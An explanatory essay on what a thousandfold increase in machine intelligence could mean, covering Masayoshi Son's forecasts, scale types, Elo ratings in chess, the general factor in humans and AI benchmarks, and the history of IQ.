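# What a Thousandfold Increase in Machine Intelligence Would Mean, and How It Could Be Measured

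## What would have to be true for "a thousand times more intelligent" to mean something?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. His definition includes no number, but some forecasters expect machines ten, a thousand or ten thousand times as intelligent as people. These multiples are hard to interpret because there is no agreement on a unit of intelligence, on what zero intelligence would be, or on whose intelligence should be the baseline.

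The best-known multiples of human intelligence come from Masayoshi Son, founder and chief executive of SoftBank, the Japanese investment group that controls the chip designer Arm and is a major backer of OpenAI. In February 2017, Son told the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona that within thirty years a computer would have an IQ 1,000 times that of the average human (Pressman, 2017, *Computers Will Be Smarter Than People In 30 Years, SoftBank CEO Says*). In his 2024 annual message to shareholders, he forecast an AI "ten thousand times more intelligent than humans" in about ten years (Son, 2024, *Realizing Artificial Super Intelligence (ASI) for the Evolution of Humanity*).

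### What the forecasts leave open

The 2017 figure is uncertain. Fortune's *SoftBank Predicts Big Things for ARM's Internet of Things Business* (2017), a Reuters story about the same speech, reports that Son predicted a machine with an IQ of 10,000, which is 100 times the average person's score of 100. A thousand times the average would be 100,000, so two reports of one speech, published on the same site on the same morning, differ by a factor of ten. The lower figure is probably right. The trade publication Total Telecom (2017) also reported 10,000, and a SoftBank slide deck from November 2015 listed "IQ 10k" for artificial intelligence beside 100 for the average person (SoftBank, 2015). Ten thousand was therefore an IQ score in 2015 and 2017, but by 2024 it had become a multiplier, and Son's 2024 message does not explain where the multiplier comes from.

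The 2015 SoftBank deck also compares machines with people by counting the transistors on a chip. It gives 3 billion for 2010, 30 billion for 2018, when it expected chips to overtake the human brain, and 3 quadrillion for 2040. By that count, the 2040 chip is 100,000 times the brain. The IQ slide a few pages earlier puts artificial intelligence at 100 times the average person. The difference comes from the choice of measure rather than from the imagined machines. One number is a ratio of transistor counts and the other a ratio of IQ scores, and the deck gives no rule for converting transistors into IQ.

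The phrase also needs a fixed comparison group, and Son's has varied. In October 2023 he predicted that by 2030 AI would be ten times as intelligent as all of humanity, according to Fortune's *Softbank’s CEO says you’ll end up like a mindless goldfish* (2023). The 2024 shareholder message compares AI with "humans". *SoftBank’s billionaire CEO says he was put on Earth* (Daniel, 2024) describes his forecast as a machine 10,000 times smarter than "even the most intelligent person on the planet". In Riyadh in October 2024, Son made the comparison with "a human brain" and gave the date as 2035, according to Republic World's *SoftBank's Son says artificial super intelligence to exist by 2035*.

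These four statements can mean very different things. Suppose intelligence adds up across people. With roughly eight billion people alive, ten times all of humanity is eighty billion times one person, so the 2023 forecast is eight million times larger than the 2024 forecast and due several years sooner. If humanity together is instead only as intelligent as its cleverest member, the 2023 forecast is a thousand times smaller than the one Daniel reported. Son has not said which he means, and his sentence fits both readings.

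Son came closest to specifying the multiple in a December 2025 meeting with the South Korean president, Lee Jae Myung. He said that the difference between the human brain and the goldfish is 10,000 times, and that in future people would be the fish, according to RTÉ's *Softbank's Son says super AI could make humans like fish*. Humans and goldfish can both be examined, but the comparison doesn't specify what about them differs by a factor of 10,000. It could be the number of nerve cells, the mass of the brain or the range of things the animal can do, and there is no reason to expect the same factor for each.

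If "a thousand times more intelligent" is only a figure of speech, then a thousand and ten thousand are the same forecast, and no future observation could favour one over the other. That is a fair reading of a speech at a trade show, and Son sometimes omits the number. In *Leading ASI's Four Key Areas to Become the No. 1 Platform Provider*, Son (2026) writes only that AI will "far surpass human intelligence". People in the software business likewise say "10x engineer" to mean someone who gets far more done, without having measured the engineer's mind, but even that phrase has a quantity somewhere behind it, such as working code delivered or money earned for the employer. Son's number has also lasted. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) was still attributing the factor of 10,000 to him, in a story about his disagreement with Elon Musk over data centers in orbit.

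In the 2024 shareholder message, Son also writes that superintelligent AI could cut traffic accidents to a ten-thousandth of today's level. This may be far too optimistic, but it is clear. A country with 300,000 accidents a year would have 30. Anyone can count accidents, zero means there were none, and the comparison is with the present year. The claim about intelligence has the same form but does not specify the quantity, the scale, or whom the AI is being compared with.

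The philosopher Toby Ord separates two of these blanks. Models of AI systems that improve their successors usually represent a system's capability with a single letter, and Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, finds it "remarkably unclear" what that letter should represent. One reason is that even researchers who think intelligence is real and important disagree about what it is. Most AI testing measures what share of a set of tasks a system can do, but the AI researcher François Chollet holds that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new capabilities, or capability per unit of input, such as training data or computation. If two systems had identical test results but one had learned from a thousandth of the data, they would be equally intelligent by the first measure, while by Chollet's, if data is the input that counts, the one that used less data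 would be a thousand times more intelligent.

Ord's second problem gets much less attention. Even if everyone agreed on the quantity, and on a complete ranking of every AI system from least to most intelligent, the ranking would not determine what numbers to assign to the systems. Without those numbers, we could not say that one system is a thousand times more intelligent than another. To examine this problem on its own, we will use a working definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many different environments, and leave aside whether that ability is one thing.

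### Orders of magnitude and logarithms

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a thousand is three orders of magnitude (10 × 10 × 10) and ten thousand is four. The base-10 logarithm of a number is the number of these factors, which doesn't have to be whole. The log of 1,000 is 3, and the log of 2 is about 0.30, because ten to the power 0.30 is about 2.

Logarithms turn multiplication into addition. If a quantity doubles every year, its values run 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, and their graph curves upwards. The logarithms of those values run 0, 0.30, 0.60, 0.90, 1.20, and their graph is a straight line. Both graphs contain the same information about the growth. The growth is called exponential on the first graph and linear on the second, so "exponential" describes a quantity together with a choice of scale. The word also doesn't specify how large a gap is at any one date. Son's multiple has no unit,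 and when he said in June 2026 that superintelligence would be "exponentially smarter than all of us" (Quartz, 2026), he replaced it with a growth pattern but gave no rate.

### Four kinds of scale

The standard vocabulary for this problem comes from *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946). S. S. Stevens was a Harvard psychologist who studied how to measure sensations such as loudness, where the meaning of "twice as much" is as unclear as it is for intelligence. The paper sorts scales by what one can do to all their numbers at once without losing information. The more changes a scale allows, the less its numbers mean.

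| Scale | Changes that lose nothing | What the numbers establish | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any swap of one set of distinct labels for another | Same or different | Numbers on football shirts |
| Ordinal | Any change that keeps the order | More or less | Finishing places in a race |
| Interval | Multiply by a positive constant, then add any constant | How one difference compares with another | Degrees Celsius |
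| Ratio | Multiply by a positive constant | How many times as much | Kelvin, metres |

An ordinal scale shows only the order of AI systems by ability, so multiples on it depend on an arbitrary choice of numbers. If three systems are numbered 1, 2 and 3 from least to most able, numbering them 1, 2 and 2,000 would give the same information. The best system's number would then be two thousand times the worst's instead of three times, with no change in either system.

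Interval scales are more misleading because they look so much like real measurement. A thermometer marked in Celsius has equal steps. The difference between 10 and 20 degrees is the same as the difference between 20 and 30, and this stays true after conversion to Fahrenheit. But zero is only the freezing point of water, chosen for convenience, so in Celsius an oven "a thousand times as hot" as a room at 0 °C would also be at 0 °C. If the room is at 20 °C, a forecaster who predicts an oven a thousand times as hot and works in Celsius gets 20,000 °C. One who works in Fahrenheit starts from 68 °F and gets 68,000 °F, or about 37,800 °C. A third uses the kelvin scale, which starts at absolute zero, the lowest possible temperature. This forecaster starts from 293 K and gets 293,000 K, or nearly 293,000 °C. All three have made the same prediction, but the hottest oven is more than fourteen times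 as hot as the coolest, measured in kelvin.

Only the forecaster with the kelvin thermometer has made a claim about heat, since the other two claims depend mostly on where Celsius and Fahrenheit put their zeros. Measurement theorists call this the problem of meaningfulness, and *Basic Measurement Theory*, a mathematical treatment of measurement in psychology, has a section by that name. The usual criterion is that a numerical statement is meaningful only if its truth or falsity stays the same under every change permitted on the scale. Of the four types of scale, only a ratio scale allows "a thousand times as much" to meet this criterion.

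Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object to using Stevens's scheme as a guide for statistical software. They write that such use ignores both the classical criticisms of the scheme and decades of work in data analysis, and they reject the idea that a label on the data should settle which analyses a researcher may run. Even if they are right, the point about ovens holds, because a multiple that changes when someone moves an arbitrary zero is not a fact about the thing measured, however the data are labeled.

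### A worked case from chess

Chess has the best data of any mental skill. Games have clear results, players meet repeatedly, and machines have played against people for decades. If a thousandfold gain in ability has a definite meaning for any skill, it should have one for chess.

Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a player who wins three games in four has odds of 3 to 1. In the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of contests, each player has a strength, and the odds that one player beats another are the ratio of their strengths. If Anna's strength is 30 and Boris's is 10, Anna's odds of beating Boris are 3 to 1. Strengths of 300 and 100 would give the same odds. Strength is therefore on a ratio scale, which means that the only way to change the numbers without changing the odds is to multiply them all by the same constant. Zero also has a definite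 meaning on this scale, since a player of strength zero would never beat anybody.

Chess players do not use strengths, however. They use Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, and as Ord points out, an Elo rating is just the logarithm of Bradley-Terry strength, with some arbitrary constants to make the numbers resemble an older ranking system. In the usual form, a player of strength *s* has the rating

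$$R = 400 \log_{10} s + c$$

where *c* fixes where the scale starts and 400 fixes the size of a point. Subtract one player's rating from another's and *c* drops out:

$$R_A - R_B = 400 \log_{10}\left(\frac{s_A}{s_B}\right)$$

In the Elo system, player A's lead over player B is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the odds that A beats B. If those odds measure relative strength, a player a thousand times as strong as another leads by 400 × 3 = 1,200 points.

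| Lead in Elo points | Ratio of strengths, or odds | Expected share of the points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 120 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

(Chess has draws, which count as half a point each, so strictly these are ratios of expected points and not of games won. For the arithmetic it makes no difference.)

Because the model treats odds as ratios of strengths, it predicts that a player with a thousand times Boris's strength also has a thousand times Boris's odds against Clara, Dmitri and everybody else. That prediction could turn out to be false. People get odds of 1,000 to 1 by chaining smaller odds together, not by playing thousands of lopsided games. If A beats B at 10 to 1, B beats C at 10 to 1, and C beats D at 10 to 1, the model multiplies the three to get 1,000 to 1 for A against D. The result can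 be wrong if one player's style happens to trouble another, and the longer the chain, the more the result depends on the model rather than on actual games.

If a chess program improves by 50 Elo points a year, its ratings form a straight line on a graph, and a commentator could fairly describe its progress as steady and linear. But each 50-point gain multiplies its strength by 10^(50/400), or about 1.33. The program therefore gets a third stronger every year, doubles in strength about every two and a half years, and is a thousand times as strong after twenty-four, so a commentator could also fairly call its progress exponential. Ord notes that papers do describe the progress of chess programs as linear, and contrast its slowness with faster progress in other fields, when the same results could be described as exponential. He thinks it is unclear which description is best, and that for overall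 measures of AI progress there may be no fact of the matter.

The natural comparison for Son's forecasts is between a machine and a human champion. If, in round numbers, the world chess champion is rated 2,800 and the strongest engine 3,600, the engine's 800-point lead gives it odds of 100 to 1, making it a hundred times as strong as the champion. Chess is the standard example of a game in which machines have left people far behind, yet a thousandfold lead would be ten times as large and would require a rating of 4,000.

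But one cannot really subtract the champion's 2,800 from the engine's 3,600, because the two ratings come from separate pools. Humans earn their ratings against other humans, and engines earn theirs against other engines, on hardware and at time limits that the testers choose. Each pool has its own constant *c*. Only games between the pools could tie the two constants together, and champions now rarely play serious games against top engines on equal terms. If the engine list runs 200 points too high relative to the human list, the engine is about 32 times as strong as the champion, and if it runs 200 points too low, about 316 times. An uncertainty of 200 points either way therefore produces a tenfold range in estimated strength.

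The choice of human matters even more. A chess champion rated 2,800 stands 1,200 points above a club player rated 1,600. By this measure, the champion is a thousand times as strong as the club player, and the engine is a hundred thousand times as strong as the club player. In chess, then, a thousandfold difference in ability already exists between people.

How much a further thousandfold gain improves a player's score depends on the opponent. It takes a player from half the points to nearly all of them against an equal opponent, but adds only about one point in every thousand games against an opponent the player already beats at odds of 1,000 to 1.

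### What a scale of intelligence has to supply

Chess ability comes closer than any everyday notion of intelligence to making a factor of a thousand meaningful, and it shows that the scale must have a true zero, a point at which none of the quantity is left. Bradley-Terry strength, unlike Elo, has a true zero. A score of zero on a test is usually not a true zero, because it means that the questions were too hard and an easier test would have measured some ability. Forty correct answers are twice as many as twenty, just as 3 quadrillion transistors are 100,000 times as many as 30 billion, but it does not follow that forty correct answers reflect twice as much ability.

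The unit must also be stable, meaning that a step is the same size at the bottom of the scale as at the top, and the same size next year as this year. In chess, to the extent that the rating model is right, a 400-point difference changes the odds by a factor of ten, both between beginners and between grandmasters. But if the questions on a test get harder towards the end, the step from 10 to 11 correct answers and the step from 90 to 91 are different amounts of ability, and no one can say how many of the first make up one of the second.

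The third requirement, which people most often overlook, is a reason to prefer the scale to its own logarithm. Strength meets the first two requirements, yet a scale on which a thousandfold gain adds 1,200 points serves chess players well. Sound, Stevens's own subject, also has a useful logarithmic scale. When a sound's power increases a thousandfold, its level rises by 30 decibels, and by the rule of thumb from Stevens's experiments a listener hears it as about eight times as loud. The factor of a thousand is useful to an engineer who pays for the electricity, but a neighbour trying to sleep has good reason to use the factor of eight.

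Ord gives an example that is closer to AI. One can describe a system's reliability by the percentage of tasks it gets right, or by how long it goes on average between mistakes. If a system improves from one mistake in 100 tasks to one in 100,000, it is a thousand times better by the second measure. By the first, it has gone from 99% to 99.999%, an improvement of about one per cent. Both measures are valid, with a true zero and an exact definition. The thousandfold figure matters to a user who needs a chain of ten thousand steps without an error, because the old system would almost certainly fail and the new one would succeed about nine times in ten. The one per cent figure is the relevant one for a user who asks one question a day and checks the answer. People could use multiples on a scale of intelligence to predict what a system would do only if some consequence in the world tracked the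 number. And before any scale can meet these conditions, it needs a single quantity to measure.

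## Is intelligence a single quantity?

The ability to achieve goals in many different environments could be one ability or a collection of abilities. If it is a collection, a forecast of a thousandfold gain is incomplete in the same way as "a thousand times better at sport". The forecast needs to specify which abilities it covers and, if it covers all of them, how to combine them into one measure.

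### The case against a single scale

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay on his blog The Technium, that intelligence is a collection of abilities. He rejects the familiar graph that draws intelligence as one line, with a small animal at the bottom, a genius further up and future machines above both. He compares this line to the old ladder of life, which put fish below reptiles and reptiles below people. Evolution has no such ladder, because every living species has the same three billion years of successful reproduction behind it, and he thinks intelligence has none either. No single measurement puts a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus in order. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which is far beyond any person, and a pocket calculator is better at arithmetic than the person using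 it. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

Kelly also predicts that no single AI will do everything people do better than they do it. He points out that machines as a class can outrun and outlift us, yet two hundred years after the industrial revolution no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does. He attributes this to engineering trade-offs, because a general design loses to specialised ones at each job. The squirrel and the calculator support his point about ranking, since neither mind is ahead overall in those cases. His prediction is weaker, because a general machine can lose to every specialised machine and still beat people, and Kelly gives no reason to think that the trade-offs would stop it just below the human level.

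The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) give a more careful version of the argument in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They build on the work of the philosopher Susan Schneider, who calls AI systems "savant systems" if they far exceed people in some abilities and fall well short of them in others. Schneider warns that anyone who expects humanlike AI to signal that superintelligence is near may be caught off guard, because humanlike AI may never come. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call savant systems strange because their strengths and weaknesses don't follow the familiar human pattern.

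Chilson and Schwitzgebel treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. Even a very simple system achieves some goals in some environments, and no finite system achieves every goal in every environment, so intelligence comes in degrees. But a system has a separate degree of it for each kind of goal and each kind of environment. A chess program cannot find its way to city hall, and a self-driving car cannot make a legal chess move. To get a single number, somebody has to list the kinds of task, decide how much each one counts, score the system on all of them and choose a formula to combine the scores. The formula could be an average, or it could give a low total to any system that fails badly at something important. Chilson and Schwitzgebel hold that any list and any set of weights would be arbitrary. If one scoring method gives a system an intelligence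 of 3.56, another method, about as plausible, will give it a very different number.

An invented example shows how this happens. Two systems take three tests, one of mathematics and two of other abilities, each marked out of 100. One set of weights counts mathematics for 60% of the total and the other two tests for 20% each. A second set counts mathematics for 20% and the other two for 40% each.

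| | Mathematics | Interpreting images | Planning | Total with mathematics at 60% | Total with mathematics at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90 | 30 | 40 | 68 | 46 |
| System B | 50 | 80 | 60 | 58 | 66 |

System A is more intelligent by the first total and system B by the second. Equal weights do not solve the problem, because the result still depends on how the designer divides up the list. With equal weights on the three tests, B wins by 63 to 53. Suppose the designer instead lists algebra, geometry and statistics as three separate abilities, and each system gets its old mathematics mark in all three. Mathematics then makes up 60% of the five-item list, and A wins by 68 to 58, even though the systems are unchanged and every item still has equal weight.

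The weights could come from the purpose of the measurement. An employer might weight each task by the wages it now costs, and Legg and Hutter's mathematical definition of intelligence gives simpler environments more weight. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would reply that human purposes favour the tasks and places that humans happen to like. Dolphins could just as well give more weight to echolocation, and humans would score poorly. That seems right, but a forecast about the human economy can reasonably use human weights, as long as the forecaster says so and makes clear that the resulting multiple is about wages.

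Chilson and Schwitzgebel write that a single scale loses a huge amount of information only to the extent that the different abilities correlate weakly. If systems that are good at one thing are nearly always good at the others, the choice of weights hardly changes the ranking. A system that is better than another at everything ranks higher whatever the weights.

### When one system is better at everything

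Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligent AI would kill us all, agree with the critics that intelligence is not a single quantity. In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, a page on the book's website, they write that intelligence is complicated and that more of it may not always bring more power. But they add that there are levels AI hasn't reached. Animal intelligence is not a single quantity either, and humans are still far ahead of chimpanzees. A similar gap could open between AI and us.

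The clearest case of such a gap is dominance, in which one system beats another at every ability on the list. The better system then gets the higher total under any positive weights, or under any other formula in which a higher score on one ability raises the total. Superintelligence as Bostrom defines it comes close to dominance over people. It would score higher than people under almost any weights a person might propose, so his definition needs no scale.

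People are not better than chimpanzees at everything. One commenter on the forum post *Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI* bets that a chimpanzee would be better than a trained athlete at working out a good path through the trees. Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison still holds, because the chimpanzee's skill does not offset the abilities that took people to the moon. But this argument relies on weighting abilities by their results, and it does not quantify the gap.

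The post makes Kelly's case with newer material. Its author asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for a text of exactly 269 words and got 401, though the system could write computer code and use dozens of human languages. No human being has such a profile, the author argues, so people and AI do not fit on one line. A commenter replies that AI will probably go from worse than humans at almost everything to better at almost everything in less than five years. In that case the line would be misleading during those years but work reasonably well before and after them. Another commenter gave the 269-word task to OpenAI's o3, which got it right. Single failures like this one are good evidence that AI did not yet dominate humans at the time, but they go out of date too quickly to be good evidence that it never will.

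Dominance ranks two systems but doesn't determine how many times better one is overall, even when every ability is measured on a ratio scale. Suppose we measure two systems by jobs finished per hour, and the newer one is 2 times as fast at translation, 10 times as fast at programming and 1,000 times as fast at bookkeeping. It is ahead under any weights. The plain average of the three ratios makes it 337 times as good. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ratios together and takes the cube root, makes it 27 times as good. For a customer whose work takes the older system an hour in each of the three areas, the newer one is about 5 times as fast, because it still needs half an hour for the translation. Depending on the weights, the average can be anywhere between 2 and 1,000.

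These methods all give a factor of a thousand only if the newer system is a thousand times as fast at everything. Read that way, "a thousand times more intelligent" needs no weights, but it is a far stronger claim than superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, and it requires every ability on the list to be measured on a scale with a true zero.

Dominance, where one system beats another at every ability, is also rare when the abilities are unrelated. If we compare two randomly chosen systems on three unrelated abilities, one will beat the other at all three in a quarter of cases. With ten, this happens in one case in 512. Whether we can rank minds without deciding how much each ability counts therefore depends mostly on how strongly their abilities are correlated.

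### The general factor in people

In people, different mental abilities are quite strongly correlated. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed that a single general intelligence, or *g*, explains this. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reviews the later research. Researchers have found the positive correlations across many sets of tests and many populations. Measures of *g* from independently built test batteries correlate with one another at more than 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement, and *g* predicts job performance, education and health.

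Researchers usually summarize this pattern with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation (variance) among the people tested. The share of variance that this first component accounts for measures the strength of the general factor. It is typically 40 to 60% in human test batteries, compared with about 10% for ten unrelated tests.

Such a share does not prove that people have one underlying ability. Krakauer separates psychometric *g*, the statistical pattern, from psychological *g*, a real mental capacity that causes the pattern. Many researchers accept the first and reject the second. Godfrey Thomson suggested in 1916 that tests correlate because each one samples from a large stock of small mental processes, and the samples overlap. If the mind consisted of 1,000 unrelated skills and each test drew on 500 of them at random,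 any two tests would share about 250 skills and have a correlation of 0.5. The first component of ten such tests would account for 55% of the variance, well inside the human range, even though such a mind has no general ability. Other researchers propose that abilities start out separate and help one another develop as a child grows.

### The general factor in AI models

The same method works on AI, with models in place of people and benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) in place of mental tests. An early example is *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024), which applied it to 77 language models from 21 families, none yet trained to follow instructions. The first component was roughly an average of the scores on all eight benchmarks used. The next two corresponded to reasoning and programming, and the three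 together accounted for about 97% of the variance.

*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, published in 2025 by the research organisation Epoch AI, analyses the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results on many benchmarks into one score per model. It reports one large component and a much smaller one of borderline significance. Models that scored high on the smaller component were good at carrying out tasks on a computer and weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. The highest scorers were all from Anthropic's Claude series, hence the name "Claudiness". Krakauer (2026) also found a single dominant factor, as did Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*. Krakauer compares his result with that of Ilić and Gignac, who analysed by far the most models.

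| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Share of variance on the first component or factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | nearly 80% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | about 66% |
| Epoch AI | those with at least 8 scores | those created since 2023, from a set of 39 | about half |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

These percentages all support the same conclusion, but the differences between them mean little. The share depends on which benchmarks are included, and it tends to be higher when they are few and similar. Krakauer's five cover general knowledge, science, mathematics and programming. Epoch AI's much wider set includes video, computer use and a factory-building game, and Epoch AI had to estimate many scores because many models had not been tested on every benchmark. The number of factors is also in dispute. The *ADELE technical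 blog*, on AI evaluation, points out that one earlier analysis of language models found three factors and another found one. It attributes such conflicts partly to the choice of tests, noting that psychologists needed decades to assemble tests that covered most of human intelligence and that AI may need different ones.

The strong general factor seems hard to reconcile with the many reports of "jagged" AI, which does very well on some problems and fails on others that look similar or easier. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell writes that having one skill often predicts having similar skills in humans, but not in AI. She describes a test in which researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems. One problem asked how many kiwis Oliver has after picking 44 on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday,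 and mentioned that five of Sunday's kiwis were a bit small. The answer is 190 whatever the size of the kiwis, but every model in the study did substantially worse when such details were added.

Both findings can be true because they rest on different comparisons. The general factor comes from comparing AI models with one another, while jaggedness comes from comparing a model's strengths and weaknesses with a person's. If the same tasks are hard for all models but easy for people, the models can be ranked consistently from worst to best, and each will still look jagged compared with a person.

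Haznitrama and colleagues found both in the same study. They gave ten models from 2025 three tests that neuropsychologists use on patients. In one test, the player opens boxes to look for hidden tokens and should avoid boxes that can't contain one. The human volunteers lost points mostly because they forgot which boxes they had opened, and they scored 0.98 out of 1 when they had a record of their moves. The models always had that record, but several still scored near zero on the hard version with pictures. For eight of the ten models, the versions that people found hard were no harder than the rest, or were even easier. The pattern of difficulty for the other two, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, matched the volunteers' patterns about as well as those matched one another. The study had only 11 volunteers, and newer models may have closed some of these gaps. But it shows why a scale that ranks AI models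 well may not work for people, and "a thousand times more intelligent than humans" needs a scale that works for both.

### Models that improve at everything together

Suppose a researcher measures the height, vocabulary, arithmetic and running speed of 500 children between the ages of four and fourteen. The measurements will correlate because all four generally increase with age. The first principal component will account for most of the variance, but it will mostly reflect age rather than a single ability behind both height and arithmetic.

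AI models may be in a similar position. Later models are usually trained with more computation and data, and they do better at nearly everything. Ruan and colleagues found that within each family of models the first component rises almost linearly with the logarithm of training computation. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. The median is 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics benchmarks, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Epoch AI warns that such correlations tend to be higher when the models span many years, since models from 2019 and 2025 will rank in the same order on almost any test.

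Krakauer tried to remove the effect of shared progress over time. Release date alone explained between 47% and 72% of the variance on each of his five benchmarks. When he looked only at how far each model was above or below the trend for its date, the first component still explained 77% of the variance, down from 90%. So shared progress inflates the general factor but doesn't account for most of it. Part of what remains could still be due to model size, because companies release small and large models at the same time, and the large ones usually do better at everything.

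Krakauer also thinks that the general factor is weakening as AI companies specialise. Its share was 92% among seven models from the year to March 2024 and 77% among seven from the following six months, but seven models are very few for such a conclusion. He also finds that once he removes the general factor, most of the remaining correlations between benchmarks are negative, averaging −0.24. He takes this as a sign that models gain in one ability at the expense of another. But all five benchmarks count almost equally in his general factor, so removing it is nearly the same as subtracting each model's own average. Each model's remaining scores must then sum to about zero, and with five benchmarks this alone would push the average correlation to around −0.25. The groupings that remain after the subtraction are more informative. Advanced mathematics and science still go together, and so do simple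 arithmetic and programming.

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general factor, which it calls "deep" and "contingent". In the deep case, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so raising it improves performance on all of them. In the contingent case, the abilities are separate, and models improve at all of them because customers want them all and developers pay for the work on each. Both cases would produce similar benchmark scores. Epoch AI takes the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent case, since Anthropic concentrated on programming and its models did not become exceptional at mathematics as a by-product. A better test would be a benchmark of something unusual that no developer has trained for. Scores that followed the general factor would favour the deep explanation, but outsiders cannot easily choose such a benchmark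 because they do not know what developers have trained for.

In the deep case, the systems would at least contain something that could grow by a factor of a thousand, whether or not anyone could measure it. In the contingent case, the general factor is closer to an index of how much work developers have put into improving the systems on all kinds of tasks.

### A ranking without a zero or a unit

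A strong general factor justifies ranking models by intelligence, but not saying how many times more intelligent one is than another. When most of the variation lies along one line, two people who choose different but reasonable weights will put most models in the same order, so the objection from Model X and Model Y is much weaker. The first component's share of the variance measures how consistent the differences between models are across benchmarks, not how large they are. If every model's distance from the average doubled on every benchmark, the first component would still explain the same percentage of the variance.

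Scores on the general factor also can't be used to say how many times more intelligent one model is than another. Krakauer converts them to a scale from 0 to 100, on which GPT-3.5 Turbo gets 14 and GPT-4 gets 58, which would make GPT-4 about four times as intelligent. But zero on this scale is the score of Llama 2 70B Chat, the weakest model in his sample, so every other model would be infinitely more intelligent than Llama 2, even though it could hold a conversation and write simple programs. If he had set the zero 50 points lower, at some weaker model, GPT-4 would be only 1.7 times as intelligent as GPT-3.5 Turbo.

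The unit is just as arbitrary. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026), Gregory Lewis notes that GPT-5's ECI score went from 2.7 to 150 because Epoch AI changed the scale. IQ scores also rest on a convention. Lewis argues that even the relative sizes of the steps between models come from modelling assumptions, so benchmark data are only ordinal.

He compares this with football. Everyone agrees that Zinedine Zidane was a better player than the average professional, who is better than the average child in a playground, but there is no natural scale for these gaps. In abilities that do have a natural scale, such as running speed, the best players are only slightly ahead of other professionals, but they can be ahead by orders of magnitude in championships and lifetime earnings.

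## Do human intelligence tests supply a unit?

Psychologists have scored human mental ability for more than a century, and Son used their scale when he predicted a machine with an IQ of 10,000. IQ was once a ratio, the kind of number a thousandfold forecast needs. Psychologists abandoned the ratio because it did not work for adults, and today's IQ ranks a person against others.

### From a ratio to a rank

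The French psychologists Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon designed their test to compare a child with other children. *The Binet-Simon Measuring Scale for Intelligence*, a 1911 account, describes 56 tasks and questions for normal children aged three to thirteen, arranged by age. A child who did as well as the average nine-year-old had a mental age of nine. Later testers divided mental age by actual age, multiplied by 100 and called the result the intelligence quotient, or IQ. A six-year-old with a mental age of nine had an IQ of 150.

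Age has a true zero, so nine years is one and a half times six years. That does not mean the average nine-year-old is one and a half times as intelligent as the average six-year-old, just as the average nine-year-old is not one and a half times as tall. An eight-year-old with a thousand times the average IQ would have a mental age of 8,000, which has no meaning because nobody lives that long and so there is no average performance at that age to compare with.

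The ratio fails long before that. Thurstone (1926), in *The Mental Age Concept*, pointed out that average test performance stops rising at about age sixteen. Forty-year-olds then get the same average score as sixteen-year-olds, so that score corresponds to every mental age from 16 to 40. Testers could settle on the lowest of these ages, but an adult who scores above the norm would still have no mental age, because no age group has an average that high. Thurstone wanted to discard both mental age and IQ, and to report where a person stands among people of the same age.

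Modern tests keep the name IQ, but they measure how far a person's score is from the average in standard deviations. The standard deviation is a measure of how widely scores are spread. If scores follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, about two-thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the average. Test makers set the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, so an IQ of 130 is two standard deviations above the average and higher than the scores of about 98% of people.

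### A thousand times the average IQ

A thousand times the average IQ is 100,000, which is 6,660 standard deviations above the average. In a normal distribution, the chance that a random person scores that high is one in a number with more than nine million digits. Son's figure of 10,000 is 660 standard deviations above the average.

But the average of 100 and the standard deviation of 15 are conventions. Individual parts of some IQ tests use 10 and 3 instead, some admission tests have used 500 and 100, and statisticians often prefer 0 and 1.

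| Average | Standard deviation | A thousand times the average | Distance above the average, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 | 100,000 | 6,660 |
| 500 | 100 | 500,000 | 4,995 |
| 10 | 3 | 10,000 | 3,330 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the average score is set at 0, a thousand times the average is still 0, so a machine with that score would only match the average person. On the usual scale, an IQ of 0 is 6.67 standard deviations below the average, not an absence of intelligence. If scores followed the normal curve that far, about one person in 77 billion would score 0 or less.

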